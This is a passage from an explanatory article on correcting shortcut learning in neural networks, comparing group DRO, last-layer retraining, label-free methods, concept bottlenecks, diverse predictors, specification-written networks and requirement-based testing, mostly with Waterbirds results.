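
If developers cannot balance the data, they can change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead chose the parameters θ that solve

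minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g).

They call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Suppose that 95% of the forum's comments belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority group. One filter has an average loss of 0.05 on the majority and 0.90 on the minority, and another has 0.12 and 0.20. Ordinary training selects the first filter because its overall average loss is lower, at 0.0925 compared with 0.124. Group DRO selects the second because its worst group loss is lower, at 0.20 compared with 0.90.

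The new objective does not help much if the network memorises its training images, because the loss is then almost zero in every group and there is little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with training run to completion on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% and ordinary training only 6.7%, so early stopping alone does not explain the gain.

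The improvement came with a drop in average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.2%. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, so developers must already know the cue. The number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no cue they add, so two classes and ten cues give 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups. The 4,795 training images in Waterbirds would then average about two per group.

Correcting a network's reliance on one known cue can make it rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with documenting this "Whac-a-Mole" effect in 2023.

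Reweighting groups also cannot add examples that are missing from the data. In *Automated Background Swapping*, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set contained no birds on the unusual background.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may recognise the right feature and still give too much weight to the wrong one. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The network could recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds often led it to misclassify them.

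The last layer of a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a water bird or a water background counts as +1, and a land bird or a land background as −1. If the bird has a weight of 1.0 and the background 1.5, a water bird on land scores 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network classifies it as a land bird. Reducing the background's weight to 0.1 raises the score to 0.9, and the network classifies the bird correctly.

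Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large ImageNet networks. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO.

Last-layer retraining helps mainly because the retraining data is balanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ordinary training when the retraining set had the same imbalance as the original data. *ProME* (2026), which also repairs the last layer, reached 92.48% with group-labelled validation images but 73.80% with training images, where the smallest group had 56 examples. The difference was less than two points on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces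 whose smallest group had 1,387 examples.

Last-layer retraining also fails if the useful feature never reaches the last layer. In pictures like Shah and colleagues' joined images, Kirichenko and colleagues could usually recover the harder feature, but not when a digit was joined to a vehicle and the digit matched the label in every training image. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky found that networks can discard important features before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

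### Methods without group labels

Developers often don't know the groups or cannot afford to label them. Among methods described as working "without group labels", *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates those that use none from those that use them only on validation data, to choose settings. Just Train Twice (JTT) is of the second kind. It trains a network, gives more weight to the examples the network got wrong, and trains again, using group labels only to choose its settings.

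Automatic feature reweighting, another method of this kind, retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the first network finds difficult. If p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, an example's weight is proportional to

e^(−γp) / (number of examples in its class),

where the developer chooses γ. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.10 gets about 30 times the weight of one in the same class with p = 0.95. The extra weight is meant for examples in which the shortcut fails, but wrong labels can receive it too.

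The table compares worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. It includes D2CP, a method from *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) that adds a small trained part to a fixed vision transformer.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO, stopped early | Training and validation | 86.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
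| Group DRO, later result | Training and validation | 91.4% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
| Correction in use, without retraining | None | 63.8% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
| D2CP | None | 90.8% | *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing* |

The best result without group labels is now close to the best with them. D2CP beat the previous best method of its kind by 0.93 points, a small margin given that published figures for group DRO alone range from 82.2% to 91.4%. D2CP also uses a vision transformer, while most of the other results come from an older convolutional network, so better pretrained features may account for part of its score. The correction without retraining used a smaller network, which scored 45.9% before the correction.

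Worst-group accuracies can depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Those in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) differed greatly from published values, partly because the study retrained only the last layer and pooled its test data differently.

Researchers have also used Waterbirds since 2019 and know which methods score well on its worst group. Group labels may therefore influence a method's design even if the method never uses them in training, so success on this benchmark is weaker evidence that the method would work on a cue nobody has identified.

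Results on other data are less encouraging. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) concludes from earlier trials that known methods succeed only partly, often reduce overall performance, and give very different results across data sets and types of shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that group DRO and simple reweighting or resampling, all of which use group information, were among the most consistent methods across benchmarks.

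### Concept bottlenecks

A network with a concept bottleneck first estimates concepts that people have named, then uses only those estimates to choose its answer. A bird classifier might estimate whether a bird has webbed feet and a long bill before deciding whether it is a water bird. Developers can inspect the estimates and correct any that are wrong. To train the network, they need to choose the concepts and label them in the training images.

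The estimates can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the network gives "webbed feet" a score of 0.6 when the bird is over land and 0.7 when it is over water. A person would read both as "yes", but the second stage can set a threshold at 0.65 and use the background after all.

Rounding the scores to yes or no closes this channel, but it removes useful information about uncertainty, and accuracy falls if the chosen concepts are not enough to determine the answer. Rounding also does not guarantee that the score for webbed feet depends on the feet. If birds with webbed feet usually appear over water in the training images, the first stage can learn to detect webbed feet from the water, which moves the shortcut from the final label to the concept. Developers can test for this by changing the background and checking whether the concept scores change.

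### Training several different predictors

Another approach is to look for several rules that fit the data and choose among them afterwards. Networks trained with different random seeds often learn the same shortcut, so Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained predictors to be different on purpose. For each pair of predictors f₁ and f₂, they added a penalty

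cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

where the gradient ∇f(x) describes how the output changes with each part of the input. For an input with two parts, gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a penalty of 0, because each predictor depends on a different part. Identical gradients have a penalty of 1.

A picture has so many pixels that predictors can avoid this penalty by each relying on a different small set of them. Teney and colleagues therefore also penalized sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images.

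One trial used collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label in training. In each of four tests, only one of the pictures still predicted the label. Ordinary training produced a network that used only the handwritten digit, and its accuracy averaged 62.5% across the tests. The new method trained eight predictors, then fine-tuned and combined some of them. The best predictor for each test averaged 85.4%, almost the same as the 85.5% for networks trained on data from that test.

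The researchers also used tissue images from several hospitals. On images from a new hospital, accuracy was 68.4% with ordinary training, 82.5% with the best of the diverse predictors, and 86.7% with an existing method called Noisy Student.

Teney and colleagues used labelled test data to identify the best predictor, so both of their results assume perfect selection. The best predictor for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. However, a developer may need only a few labels to choose well, because accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest. Training the predictors in parallel limits the extra computing time, but memory use grows in proportion to the number of predictors.

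### Why held-out accuracy cannot choose

Suppose that rules f and g give the same answer to every input like those in the training data, but opposite answers to some new kind of input. In one possible world the purpose calls for f, and in another it calls for g. The training and held-out data are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these data must make the same choice in both. If there are two possible answers, the choice is right about each disputed input in exactly one world. On those inputs, therefore,

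error rate if f is intended + error rate if g is intended = 1.

In at least one of the worlds, the method is wrong about half or more of the disputed inputs.

Waterbirds treats the background as irrelevant, but a naturalist's app might reasonably use a bird's habitat to help identify it. Group labels, expert constraints, named concepts and labelled images from a new hospital all provide information about which rule the purpose requires.

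Methods that need none of these rely on an assumption instead. JTT assumes that the examples an early network gets wrong tend to come from the minority group. Learning from Failure assumes that the misleading feature is easier to learn than the intended one. If the intended feature is easier, the method can steer training away from it.

### Networks written from a specification

When people can state the intended rule exactly, they may not need training data. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a description of a task and write a program that set every parameter of a small network. They then tried to prove that the network was correct for every input of a stated kind, allowing for the computer's rounding errors.

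The researchers proved 12 of 15 networks exact. One of these had at first given every day of the week wrong by one day, because the language model had written a constant from memory as 4 instead of 5. The researchers also generated 30 new specifications for Claude Opus 5.5, which produced exact networks for 25 of them at the first attempt. The other five networks calculated tax to within 11 cents at every whole-dollar amount tested.

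The table compares some of the original networks with networks of the same architecture trained on examples. The figures for the trained networks are ranges over three runs.

| Task | Written network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a card number is valid | 100% | 49.3–51.0% |
| Read Roman numerals, random test set | 100% | 95.8–97.3% |
| Read numerals from 1,000 up after training on 1 to 999 | 100% | 0% |
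| Give the day of the week in centuries not used in training | 100% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Decide whether a chess king is in check | 100% | 88.9–89.1% |
| Check a completed Sudoku grid | 100% | 100% |

Training probably fails on the card-number task for the same reason as on parity, but it fails on the day-of-week task because the training dates do not determine the answers for other centuries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar limit for tax. If two tax schedules are identical up to $500,000 and their rates differ by 10 percentage points above that, the tax on $700,000 differs by $20,000. A method given only incomes up to $500,000 must be wrong by at least $10,000 on average under one of the schedules.

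The comparison is deliberately unequal, since the language model is given the rule and the trained networks are given only examples. It therefore measures what the examples leave out and doesn't show whether written networks could replace trained ones in general. The proofs were also more reliable than tests. When the researchers altered single parameters, testing on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong.

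This method assumes that the specification is complete and correct. A network that follows an outdated tax schedule can pass the proof if the specification contains the same schedule. The guarantee also covers only the stated inputs; the network for finding shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 and wrong beyond that. Nobody can write a comparable specification for abusive comments, and for tasks that can be specified this way, an ordinary program is usually simpler.

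### Testing against many requirements

People who cannot state their whole purpose can often state many parts of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) build on this idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. Their theory, Aligned-PAC, describes when success on some requirements carries over to unseen ones. It extends ordinary learning theory, known as PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, which covers generalization from some examples to others.

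They call each requirement a proxy. It consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of inputs, and the highest acceptable average loss τ. The aim is to find a network that minimises

the probability, over randomly drawn proxies, that its average ℓ on D exceeds τ.

For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it hits something in dangerous situations. If the two are averaged into one score, slightly better imitation on ordinary roads could outweigh rare collisions. If the car must instead meet a separate requirement for each proxy, imitating drivers better than required cannot make up for failing the collision requirement.

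Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many requirements a developer needs to check a finished network. Suppose the forum's team scores every loss from 0 to 1 and wants evidence that the filter misses no more than a share ε of requirements by more than a margin γ. To limit the chance of wrongly accepting a bad filter to δ, the team needs

2 ln(1/δ)/ε new requirements and ln 2/(2γ²) comments for each, both rounded up.

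With ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this is 120 requirements with 35 comments each, or 4,200 comments in all. A filter that misses more than 5% of requirements by the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 tests. The team must finish the filter before drawing the requirements at random. If the team uses the failures to improve the filter, it needs new requirements for the next test.

Another training method repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the current network fails, then combines the resulting networks. It provably satisfies all the training requirements, assuming that some single network can satisfy almost every requirement by a margin and that ordinary training finds a good enough network for every weighting. Earlier results on parity show that the second assumption can fail.

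This proof does not cover requirements that were absent from training. Researchers do not yet know how many requirements the large networks that developers use must learn from before they satisfy unseen ones. No one has yet tested the theory experimentally.

The guarantees all depend on the collection the requirements come from, so they do not cover a kind of abuse that nobody thought to include in it.
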